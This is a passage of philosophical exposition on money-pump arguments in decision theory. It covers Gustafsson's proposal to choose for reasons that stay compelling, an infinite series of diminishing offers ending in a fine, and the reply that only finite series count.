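Always taking the first way out would not be a safe policy, though. An exploiter could begin by offering to go away for a payment slightly smaller than the loss at the end of the series, and someone with this policy would pay. Gustafsson therefore suggests choosing for a reason that would still seem compelling at every later point. "Don't pay for what you can keep for free" is such a reason, but stopping after some arbitrary number of bets is not. So the gambler should refuse to pay and then refuse the first bet, which means missing a likely profit but avoiding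 exploitation.

This reply works less well if the offers continue after a refusal. Suppose a banker offers a woman 50 cents, then 25 cents, then 12.5 cents and so on forever, making each offer regardless of how she responds to the others. She keeps whatever she accepts, but must pay a $2 fine if she accepts infinitely many offers. Accepting one more offer never changes whether she has accepted infinitely many, so as long as one choice doesn't affect the others, she is better off accepting each offer. If she accepts them all, she collects $1 and pays $2, although she could have refused everything and lost nothing. Refusing the first offer wouldn't help, because she would still accept the others and pay the fine. Gustafsson's test might require her to refuse them all, but then she would be turning down money that she is better off taking whatever else she does.

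The sums here never total more than a dollar, so unlimited stakes aren't the cause of the trouble. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) examines similar cases, in which each choice in an infinite series seems justified but the whole series ends much worse than its stages suggest. It concludes that if the proposed solutions fail, these cases show that money-pump arguments are invalid.

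A defender can reply that only finite series of offers count. The pumps against cycles and against violations of independence need only a few offers, and no finite series can exploit someone who maximises expected utility. One reason to treat finite series differently is that a person with a utility function always has a best plan in them, so if she pays for nothing, the cause may lie in her preferences. In the banker's infinite series, even a person who only wants more money has no best plan, since she could always accept one more offer without incurring the fine.

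However, the restriction weakens Gustafsson's appeal to luck. If the banker's offers are possible, Gustafsson has to make an exception for them. The claim that there is no rational luck doesn't explain why that exception is acceptable when an exception for people who never meet an exploiter is not.
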